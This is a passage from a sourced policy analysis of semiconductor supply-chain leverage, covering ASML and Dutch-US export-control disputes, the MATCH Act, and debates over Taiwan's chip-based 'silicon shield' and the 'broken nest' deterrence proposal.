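| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego |
| Laser that strikes the tin | Trumpf, Germany |
| Mirrors | Zeiss, Germany |
| Electron-beam tools that find defects in wafers | HMI, an ASML subsidiary in San Jose |
| Right to use the original EUV patents | US Department of Energy |
| Control chips | Mostly American designs, made with American design software |

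Owning Cymer doesn't help ASML much in a dispute with the United States, because Cymer's San Diego factory is subject to American law. Washington could stop the production of EUV machines by blocking exports of the light source. Doing so would also hurt the United States, since TSMC uses those machines to make chips for American companies.

The American parts in ASML's machines matter more as a legal basis for controlling exports. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can allow a machine to go to Taiwan and forbid the same model to go to China, without harming American chip buyers. ASML would risk losing its American supplies if it disobeyed.

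A Dutch cutoff against the United States would be much harder to target. ASML sells mainly to Asia and the United States, and its largest customer is TSMC (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). If the Netherlands refused machines only to plants on American soil, the United States would still get most of its chips from Taiwan. To do serious damage, the Netherlands would also have to cut off Taiwan and probably South Korea, neither of which would be involved in the dispute. Germany would have to accept the losses to Zeiss and Trumpf.

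Withholding new machines would also take effect slowly because the machines already installed would keep working, like the chips already in data centres. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would work faster. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think ASML's and other foreign tools in advanced Chinese plants would stop working within a year without outside servicing, but it doubts this because local engineers could do much of the work. Taiwanese plants also have their own experienced engineers.

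### From the EUV refusal to the rules of 2024

In 2019 ASML was about to sell China its first EUV machine. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, visited the White House, and the Dutch government later stopped the sale. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead.

The United States restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment in October 2022, then asked its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told reporters that the United States could not simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised DUV machines with Rutte in January 2023, and by the end of the month the two governments had reached a deal, which they never published. At the time, a Citi analyst told Fortune (2023) that a ban on the most advanced DUV systems would not significantly change ASML's long-term growth.

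The rules that followed covered progressively older machines:

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | DUV immersion machines with overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less (ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| October 2023 | United States | Machines with overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres (including the NXT:1970i and 1980i), if bound for plants that make advanced chips |
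| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same range of overlay |
| December 2024 | United States | Re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

Under its October 2023 rule, the United States claimed authority over certain Dutch machines if they contained any controlled American parts at all, without the usual 10% or 25% threshold. The American rule stopped applying to those models in September 2024, when the Netherlands put them under its own licensing. The Dutch government thus regained formal control over ASML's exports, but on terms Washington had already set.

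### What the officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan interviewed senior former Dutch and American officials about whether ASML had given the Dutch any influence over these rules. This was a favourable case for the theory, since no middle power controls a stronger chokepoint, but most of the evidence went against the theory. The interviews suggested that without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted DUV machines when it did. One former American official said the Dutch acted because "the United States was forcing them to".

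The Americans could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why they had not used it sooner, they mostly talked about alliances, which Biden had come to office promising to repair. Some worried that allied companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken American controls in the long run. None of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder or moved faster.

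There is some evidence that the Dutch influenced American export controls. They had long complained that American etching and deposition tools helped Chinese plants manage without EUV. The October 2022 controls restricted those tools, at considerable cost to American companies such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the controls a "down payment". Former officials confirmed in the interviews that winning over the Dutch was one of the aims. But the controls also slowed Chinese chipmaking directly, and Dylan argues that the United States would not have adopted them without that effect.

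The Dutch also seemed to gain time, since ASML could ship restricted models until January 2024 under licences the government issued in September 2023. It reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Bargaining power seems to explain little of this delay. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and ASML sold as many machines as it could before the deadline. The number surprised even the Dutch government. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. In January 2024 the Dutch government gave way to the American objections and revoked licences for two of the models.

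Dylan explains the result using the political economist Susan Strange's concept of "structural power", the ability to set the rules under which others operate. American chip designs and software are present at every stage of production, so the United States can always find a legal reason to intervene and escalate further. One interviewee found it hard even to imagine the Dutch retaliating.

The study is a preview of a longer paper and rests on only a few interviews about one negotiation. Former officials may not remember, or want to admit, that they worried about retaliation from an ally. They also served an administration that was unusually reluctant to coerce allies, so a Dutch threat would have had little to deter. The interviews are good evidence that merely having ASML did not frighten Washington, but because the Netherlands never made a threat, they cannot show how Washington would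 have responded to an explicit warning. The United States also wanted Dutch help against China, which is different from a case in which the Netherlands tries to stop the United States from harming Europe.

American dependence on EUV has probably also grown since then. TSMC and its competitors need more machines to meet demand for AI chips, and Dylan expects ASML to become an important bottleneck.

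### Nexperia, 2025

China, like the United States, can retaliate against the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's major decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the executive a few days later.

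American pressure had played a part. The United States had blacklisted Wingtech in 2024, and the day before Karremans acted, it issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting on American instructions.

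China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but finished about 70% of its products in China, so China could block most of its deliveries even though the Dutch controlled its headquarters. Honda stopped a car plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. Other manufacturers warned that they had only weeks of supply left.

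China began to exempt civilian orders after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Netherlands had backed down within eight weeks over parts that often cost a few cents each, and it had needed a deal between the United States and China to get supplies moving. The supply chain was still not fully restored, because Nexperia and its Chinese unit continued to fight over wafers and payments.

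### The Greenland dispute, January 2026

Two months later, in January 2026, Donald Trump threatened to impose tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries because they opposed his plan to take over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% on 1 June.

The European Union had already prepared tariffs on €95 billion of American goods. It adopted and then suspended them in 2025, and the suspension was due to expire on 7 February, according to *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) by Bruegel, a Brussels research institute. Bruegel also wanted the EU to trigger its Anti-Coercion Instrument. This law lets the European Commission respond to economic pressure with tariffs, export restrictions or a ban on American companies bidding for public contracts, if a qualified majority of member governments first agrees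 that there has been coercion. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that Dutch party leaders welcomed the preparations for countermeasures.

*7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically* (Edwards, 2026) collects suggestions from financial analysts. Analysts at the Australian bank Macquarie proposed export taxes on goods that American buyers would struggle to replace, such as chipmaking equipment. A tax would be much milder than a cutoff. Customers with no other supplier would mostly pay it, so Europe would gain revenue and ASML would lose few orders. But American AI developers would hardly notice a somewhat higher price for one of the many machines in a chip plant.

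Trump said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January that he would not use force. Later that day, after meeting Rutte, by then NATO's secretary general, he dropped the tariffs and announced a "framework" for a deal on Greenland.

Nobody can credit this to ASML alone. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, the EU tariffs were less than three weeks from taking effect, and many members of Congress disliked the plan. One analyst Edwards quotes pointed out that European investors own $8 trillion of American shares and bonds. Another said Trump had usually retreated within a couple of weeks in 2025 when other countries stood firm. No European government had publicly threatened to stop ASML's exports. The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows export restrictions, so American officials might have worried about losing access to chipmaking machines, but there is no evidence that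 they did.

A dispute later in the year was closer to the situation that supporters of an "ASML strategy" have in mind. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. Europe's control of ASML's machines did not deter the order. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Casteels attributes its end to negotiations between Washington and the company and does not describe Europe using ASML as leverage.

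In July, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed a broader policy in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, under which ASML would sell its best machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk plans to build. In *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, Van Gerven (2026) shared their worries about AI but argued that only international agreements can set meaningful limits. Barring one buyer would be easier for the Netherlands than cutting off a country, though the American government might well treat it as an attack on an American company.

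### Does Washington need Dutch consent?

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel see a less drastic source of leverage in the United States' dependence on Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's technology out of China. They think Europe can ask for something in return for that cooperation. The Netherlands could decline to tighten its own export rules, which would not deprive American companies of anything.

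Casteels objects that this treats Europe and the Netherlands as one. Export control is mainly a national power under EU law, which lets Washington pressure a single small government. He also thinks the Netherlands would have much more trouble replacing American parts and customers than the United States would have replacing Dutch consent.

European governments successfully defied American sanctions in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. The governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the Dutch could repeat this over chipmaking machines. Europe regarded the pipeline as vital to its energy security, whereas sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also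 tacitly accepted American authority over their machines in third countries. ASML itself needs an American light source, so it has good reason to obey Washington even if the Dutch government tells it not to.

### The terms of the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would make Dutch consent much less important. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), to give its full name, began in Congress on 2 April with sponsors from both parties. The original House text would work as follows:

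- American agencies would have 60 days to list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make well in large quantities, and the Chinese plants to which the strictest rules apply.
- Allied countries that make such equipment would have 150 days to ban its sale throughout China and to stop their companies from supplying or servicing the listed plants. The agencies could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
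- If an ally did not comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines.
- The law would expire after five years.

The bill would require the equipment list to include every DUV immersion machine, however poor its overlay. It would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China. It would cover any machine with a trace of controlled American content, as well as machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. ASML could in principle buy DUV lasers from Gigaphoton of Japan instead of Cymer, but it could hardly build a modern machine without chips. Redesigning a machine without American parts would therefore no longer free it from American rules, an escape that worried some of the officials Dylan interviewed.

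Two weeks later the bill's sponsor offered a narrower version. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the change to objections from allies and American technology companies. The new text dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron make. It still required licences for servicing machines in restricted plants, but officials no longer had to refuse them. Allied pressure may have helped soften this servicing rule, which matters a great deal to ASML. The new version kept the countrywide ban on DUV immersion machines, the part of the bill aimed most directly at the company.

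The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. That would make it harder to stop, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and a president who objected to one section would have to veto the entire bill.

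### The case for the bill and against it

China now makes AI chips mainly with DUV machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are probably running in Chinese plants, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington, says these machines can almost certainly print millions of advanced chips in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI processors.

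Supporters also complain that the current rules are unfair. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials cannot service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. In a statement, Senate Democrats described this difference as one of the two main gaps the bill would close, along with China's use of front companies and subsidiaries.

A servicing ban might do less than supporters hope. ChinaTalk notes that ASML hires most of its field engineers in China locally, so they could keep repairing the machines for Chinese employers. Spare parts would be harder to find. It is unclear whether suppliers such as Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers, and Chinese firms might replace some of them. ASML's executives say a ban would encourage China to develop rival machines faster. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the targets of earlier controls, including Japan and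 South Korea, did respond by developing substitutes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will build its own industry and push ASML out of the market regardless.

According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill's prospects improved in November after reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. These reports had nothing to do with ASML's behaviour, which suggests the Dutch have little control over the outcome.

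### What ASML could lose

ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, and China accounted for between 26% and 36% of its revenue each year, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In 2024 China bought 70% of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold. Much of the income reaches other Dutch companies, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

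ASML now depends less on China because its other customers are buying much more. China's share of sales of new machines fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales for the year. In the third quarter, it made a €5 billion profit on record sales of €11.7 billion. At that rate, a fifth of sales would be about €9 billion a year. IO+ puts the possible loss at up to $9 billion, compared with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in Chinese servicing revenue that commentators usually cite.

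The shift in ASML's sales away from China makes the MATCH Act easier for the company to survive. It also makes a Dutch threat against the United States less credible, because the customers replacing China are mostly chipmakers that supply American AI companies. If the Netherlands blocked sales to them, ASML would lose far more business than it could lose under the Act.

The Dutch might also suffer Chinese retaliation, a risk their government has reason to take seriously after Nexperia. In April China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the bill became law. IO+ reports that China has since adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey another country's sanctions. The United States could then punish ASML for servicing a machine, or China could punish it for refusing.

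### Dutch and European resistance

At first the Dutch relied on persuasion. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, went to Washington in June to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, a trip he called "exceptional" in The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The timing was awkward because Lutnick had recently told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. The company denied this, saying it could account for every machine it had installed. Even while objecting to the bill, the Netherlands agreed to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains in which it had previously been only a "non-signing partner", according to Tom's Hardware.

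The Dutch government's language hardened in November, when the foreign ministry called rules that extend into other countries "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), he argued that the bill also covered technology that cannot make AI chips and said the government would try to prevent the bill from taking effect even if Congress passed it. He also objected to a double standard, since the United States allows some sales of advanced AI chips to China while demanding that allies tighten their rules.

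The government would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). EU trade ministers discussed their options on 30 November. Sjoerdsma would not say what the options were but called a joint European response "of great importance", according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). He also said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wanted the bill dropped.

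Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, stood beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris and called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch parliament told Congress in a letter that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they are supposed to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December Jetten said his cabinet would also write to Congress (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). The bill had not become law by then.

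European countermeasures could improve the Dutch position because the EU can withstand retaliation much better than the Netherlands alone. They would probably not involve ASML, because tariffs or limits on American services would spread the losses across many European industries, while a halt in EUV sales would concentrate them on one Dutch company and its German suppliers. But the EU keeps its options secret, so members of Congress have little idea how much voting for the bill would hurt the United States.

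The Dutch may have a better chance with the administration than with Congress. ChinaTalk expects American officials to enforce the law no more strictly than they have to, and the Trump administration has already held back some restrictions to protect its truce with China. If it treats ASML leniently, it is at least as likely to do so for fear of losing rare earths as for fear of losing lithography machines.

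## Taiwan's silicon shield against an attack by China

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe the island's chip industry has helped prevent a war. According to this "silicon shield" argument, China will not attack Taiwan because fighting would stop the supply of chips that China and the rest of the world need. The argument is about deterring China, which trails the United States in AI. The United States, the AI leader, is relevant to it only as Taiwan's possible protector.

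The shield also works differently from China's rare-earth controls. Taiwan does not need to threaten a cutoff, because a war would probably stop its factories whatever its government wanted. Beijing therefore has little reason to suspect a bluff. But Taiwan cannot aim the shortage at China alone, and it has no cutoff to lift in return for a concession.

### Where the idea comes from

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2001 in his book *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. Taiwan did not yet dominate leading-edge chips. Liu explains in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that Addison's argument rested on Taiwan's large role in making computer hardware, which gave the United States and other rich countries a strong reason to prevent an attack. Later versions of the argument added China's own dependence on Taiwan. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*,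 from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, describes a theory in which China would lose chips it needs if it attacked, and the United States would be more likely to intervene because it needs them too.

President Tsai Ing-wen took up the phrase in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, calling the chip industry a "silicon shield" that helps Taiwan protect itself and others when authoritarian governments try to disrupt supply chains. Her claim is narrower than the view that chips prevent an invasion, but many Taiwanese seem to hold the broader view, judging by polls that ISDP mentions. That belief may be risky. Defense Priorities, a Washington research institute that favours a restrained foreign policy, suggested in 2022 that the belief had probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. Taiwan has since announced plans to spend more than 3% of its GDP on defence.

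### How much China needs Taiwan's chips

Taiwan has about 21% of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to US International Trade Commission figures that Liu cites. It makes more than a third of all logic chips, the kind that process data, and about 92% of the most advanced ones, below 10 nanometres. The widely repeated 92% figure goes back at least to a 2021 industry report, before TSMC opened its first plant in Arizona, so Taiwan's share today is probably somewhat lower.

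China bought 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, according to ISDP. In the same year, CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* put China's self-sufficiency in chips at about 16%, against a government target of 70% by 2025. It put China's chip imports from all countries at more than $400 billion a year.

The main objection is that China's dependence on Taiwan's chips is shrinking. China's share of Taiwan's chip exports has fallen from 61.2% in 2020, and Chinese plants can now make 7-nanometre chips. The falling share is weak evidence, however, because it would also fall if China bought the same amount while other customers bought more. China assembles many imported chips into phones and computers for export, so losing them would reduce its factory jobs and export income more than its computing power. American rules already keep most of the best AI chips out of China.

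### Whether a war would stop production

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in 2021 that a sudden shutdown of a chip plant would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace. The plants also need constant supplies from abroad. An industry study counted at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is heavily concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely.

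Some American officials have nevertheless feared that China could capture the plants and use them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two behind. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist argued that if China ever faced sanctions like those on Russia, it should seize TSMC.

A captured plant might run for a while on its stocks of parts and chemicals if it was undamaged and its engineers cooperated, but it would not keep up with competitors for long without foreign tools. This makes the plants a poor reason to invade, but it does not penalize China for invading. China claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, so making the plants less valuable to capture does little to deter an attack that China would launch for other reasons.

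A blockade would threaten production less directly than an invasion would. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and many of its chipmaking materials, so a long blockade would eventually stop the factories. But China could let some ships through, including those carrying chips to its own ports. The shield is probably weaker against a limited blockade because Chinese leaders would have more control over their own losses.

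### What a war would cost

Estimates of the economic damage vary with the scenario and what the researchers counted. Defense Priorities cites an industry study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an estimate in the newspaper Nikkei Asia and a study by the research institute RAND. Bloomberg Economics later published estimates for a blockade and a war.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | Published by |
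|---|---|---|
| A year without chips from Taiwan's contract manufacturers | $490 billion in sales for makers of electronic devices | BCG, 2021 |
| Sanctions on China like those on Russia, with no American fighting | More than $2.6 trillion for the world economy | Nikkei Asia, 2022 |
| A Chinese blockade of Taiwan | About 5% of world GDP | Bloomberg Economics, 2024 |
| A war that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP | Bloomberg Economics, 2024 |
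| A year of severe war between the United States and China | 25–35% of China's GDP and 5–10% of America's | RAND, 2016 |

In the industry study, device makers lose about 12 times as much revenue as Taiwan's chipmakers. Permanently replacing the lost capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. AI has made Taiwan's chips more valuable since 2021, so a new study would probably find larger losses. Still, the industry study's $490 billion is only about a fifth of the Nikkei estimate and a twentieth of Bloomberg's estimate for a war. Chips matter a great deal, but China would face enormous losses from a war even if Taiwan made no chips.

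### Whether the loss would restrain Beijing

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, treat China's leaders as weighing the costs of attacking against the costs of holding back. Cliff (2022), in a podcast also called *Broken Nest*, spells out that reasoning. In symbols, China attacks if

$$pB+R>C$$

Here *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *B* is the value to China's leaders of taking Taiwan. *R* is their loss from leaving the dispute unresolved, for instance if Taiwan seems to be moving towards permanent separation. *C* is their expected loss from the war. Losing access to chips is one part of *C*, so the shield deters an attack only if that loss is large enough to change their decision.

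Sceptics think the economic damage would be too small to deter China. CFR argues that China's political interest in eventual unification outweighs the damage, and that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. Cliff, a specialist on the Chinese military, adds that nobody can calculate how much loss Beijing would accept, because the value of unification is mainly symbolic, since China already trades with Taiwan almost without restriction. He also doubts that governments act like a single rational person. China's leaders base their legitimacy on rising living standards and on restoring the country's greatness, and they might accept almost any national loss to avoid being blamed for losing Taiwan.

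Defense Priorities objects that if economic losses can deter China, it will wait to attack until it makes enough chips of its own. The think tank also argues that a chip shortage will not stop China if it is prepared to bear the far greater losses from fighting the United States.

The dilemma is less damaging to the theory than it appears. Deterrence succeeds if it persuades China to wait, particularly if self-sufficiency takes decades. A leader who is only just willing to risk a war might also decide against it if losing access to chips added to the damage. The sceptics' argument is strongest in a crisis over independence, when *R* would suddenly rise. When nothing forces Beijing to choose, it loses little by putting off a war, so the economic damage counts for more. Cliff's point about living standards supports this, since a depression would also threaten the party's hold on power.

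### Whether the United States would fight for chips

The United States depends heavily on Taiwan for chips. Liu cites estimates by American agencies that Taiwan supplies over 90% of US imports of advanced logic chips, and TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter. Some studies suggest that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by more than half. AI has made this dependence more serious, because a year without new chips would leave the United States with less than half the computing power it would otherwise have.

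Going to war over Taiwan would not keep the chips coming, because the fighting would probably stop the factories. American intervention protects the supply only if the prospect of it deters China from attacking. Defense Priorities questions how losing the chips could be unacceptable when a war would do far more damage.

The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and President Clinton sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the region in the 1990s, before TSMC led the industry. Chips probably strengthen an existing commitment without being its basis. TSMC's new American plants could gradually weaken the chip-related motive.

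### The broken nest proposal

McKinney and Harris wanted to make the loss of Taiwan's chip plants certain if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could still rely on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that it will fail, because they thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts told them that China's forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If *p* is already high, deterrence has to work by raising *C* or lowering *R*.

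The name comes from a Chinese proverb: "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?" The United States and Taiwan would plan openly to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would start once an invasion was confirmed. The proposal has several other parts:

- Taiwan would prepare to evacuate its chip engineers to the United States and develop weapons that could hit chip plants in mainland China.
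- It would buy arms suited to resisting a landing and get ready for a long insurgency.
- The United States and its main allies would promise economic sanctions.
- Washington might also let Japan, South Korea and Australia acquire nuclear weapons.

In exchange, the United States would lower *R* by reassuring China that it does not seek independence for Taiwan. None of this requires the United States to threaten to fight China.

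Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that these punishments add too little. He argued that a war would do so much economic damage that losing the chip industries of both Taiwan and China would be minor, and that China's government, with decades of experience crushing resistance, would not fear an insurgency. Chan also pointed out that the proposed reassurances were already American policy. Cliff largely agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year. He still sees some value in the proposal, because anything that makes an attack more damaging to China helps, but he would rely mainly on denial, since he does not accept that China can already conquer the island.

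Destroying the plants may also be unnecessary. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could disable them without force by barring American toolmakers from supplying parts and service. Destroying the plants would then matter mainly if China captured them intact and could run them for some time without that support.

It is also unclear who would carry out the threat to destroy the plants. Once an invasion began, Taiwan's government would have good reason to save them, since the country would badly need them if it survived. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest, notes that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for missiles. It favors an embargo on chip sales to China, which would spare Taiwan's industry. An automatic mechanism would remove the temptation to hold back, but a false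 alarm could trigger it.

The United States could destroy the plants itself, though this would cut off its own AI developers' chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby, Donald Trump's choice for the Pentagon's top policy post, has said the decision should not be left to Taiwan. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, has compared destroying the plants to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany. Taiwan's government strongly disliked such suggestions. Its defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would defend the country's factories against anyone who tried to bomb them, which TechSpot took to include the United States.

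The proposal may already have helped China politically, even though neither Taiwan nor the United States has adopted it. In 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly making a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". CFR fears that such talk makes Taiwanese people less willing to trust the United States or to resist an invasion.

### Whether the whole supply network deters

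Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC gets too much credit for the silicon shield. If the company could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a stronger reason to invade, because it could take over the factories and keep them running. But TSMC relies on Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

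They contrast chips with goods that a conqueror can take. Imperial Japan seized oil fields in South-East Asia, and Russia could hope to gain farmland and gas in Ukraine. Trade in such goods may even encourage war, because a country can seize them instead of buying them.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), an academic study by Pham and Scholten, tests the idea on international crises in general. It examines which crises escalated and whether the countries involved traded through complex supply chains or mainly exchanged ordinary goods. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks across cases for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. Pham and Scholten conclude that complex supply chains generally reduce the risk of escalation, and that moving production home can make war more likely. They then use Taiwan's chip industry as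 a detailed example.

The finding is relevant to Taiwan but not conclusive. The method can identify patterns, but it does not measure how much a given level of dependence reduces the chance of war. Countries with complex supply chains also tend to be richer, and many are allies, so wealth or alliances could explain the peace between them instead of trade. A study of crises also leaves out countries whose trade prevented a crisis, so it might understate the effect.

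*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, a broader study of pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, also finds that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense. Because peace can increase trade too, the study relies on improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which increased trade more for some pairs than for others. This method gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the result is an average across many countries, few of which claim a trading partner's entire territory, as China does with Taiwan.

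A leading-edge plant needs every one of its key inputs, so a single supplier could eventually disable it by refusing to help. China would gain little from persuading Germany to keep selling optics if ASML stopped supplying machines. Pham and Scholten's worry that the testudo of locked shields will fail if the allies fall out therefore slightly overstates the need for unity. Cooperation matters more for punishing China's own chipmakers, which could turn to any foreign suppliers still willing to sell to them. The network makes captured plants less useful, but that would not deter China if, as sceptics think, it would attack without expecting to use them.

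### What American chip controls do to the shield

Each American restriction on chip sales to China since 2022 has lowered *C* in the formula, because China has less to lose by attacking if it already cannot buy the chips.

Pham and Scholten consider this a serious mistake. They argue that the controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and that if it succeeds, it will have even less to lose from a war. They also draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only as long as leaders expect it to continue. If Chinese leaders conclude that their access to foreign technology will only get worse, they have less reason to protect it by staying at peace. Pham and Scholten recommend narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

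The effect so far is limited because the strictest rules apply to AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips, and Chinese firms still buy large quantities of other chips from Taiwan. The Trump administration's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China may have slightly increased China's stake, since TSMC makes that chip. By May 2026 the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Tencent and ByteDance. The MATCH Act would work in the opposite direction by denying China the DUV machines it can still import.

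Chip controls may also make an attack less likely to succeed by slowing China's development of autonomous weapons and military AI. If so, they lower *p* as well as *C*, and could either strengthen or weaken deterrence overall. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their advice assumes a risk of war spread over many years. An analyst who expects the greatest danger before 2030 might reasonably give up some long-term dependence to weaken China's forces now.

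Economic separation from China could strengthen deterrence. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes a 2026 article by the economists Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu, who model two economically integrated superpowers at risk of war over a contested territory. They use an "entry-deterrence" game, in which one side accepts a loss in advance to discourage the other from moving. If the United States depended less on China, it would lose less by fighting, so its threat to defend Taiwan might be easier to believe. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to care less about defending Taiwan if it no longer needs the island's chips. Both could be right, because trade with China gives the United States more to lose by intervening, while dependence on Taiwan gives it more reason to intervene. Washington could depend less on China without depending less on Taiwan,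 although its current policies aim to do both.

CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* describes an older worry, associated with the scholars Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin, that dependence makes states vulnerable and so leads to conflict. CSIS accepts that others can exploit a state's dependence, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022. The chip controls fit this pattern because they made China's dependence a reason to become self-sufficient.

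### Why peace so far proves little

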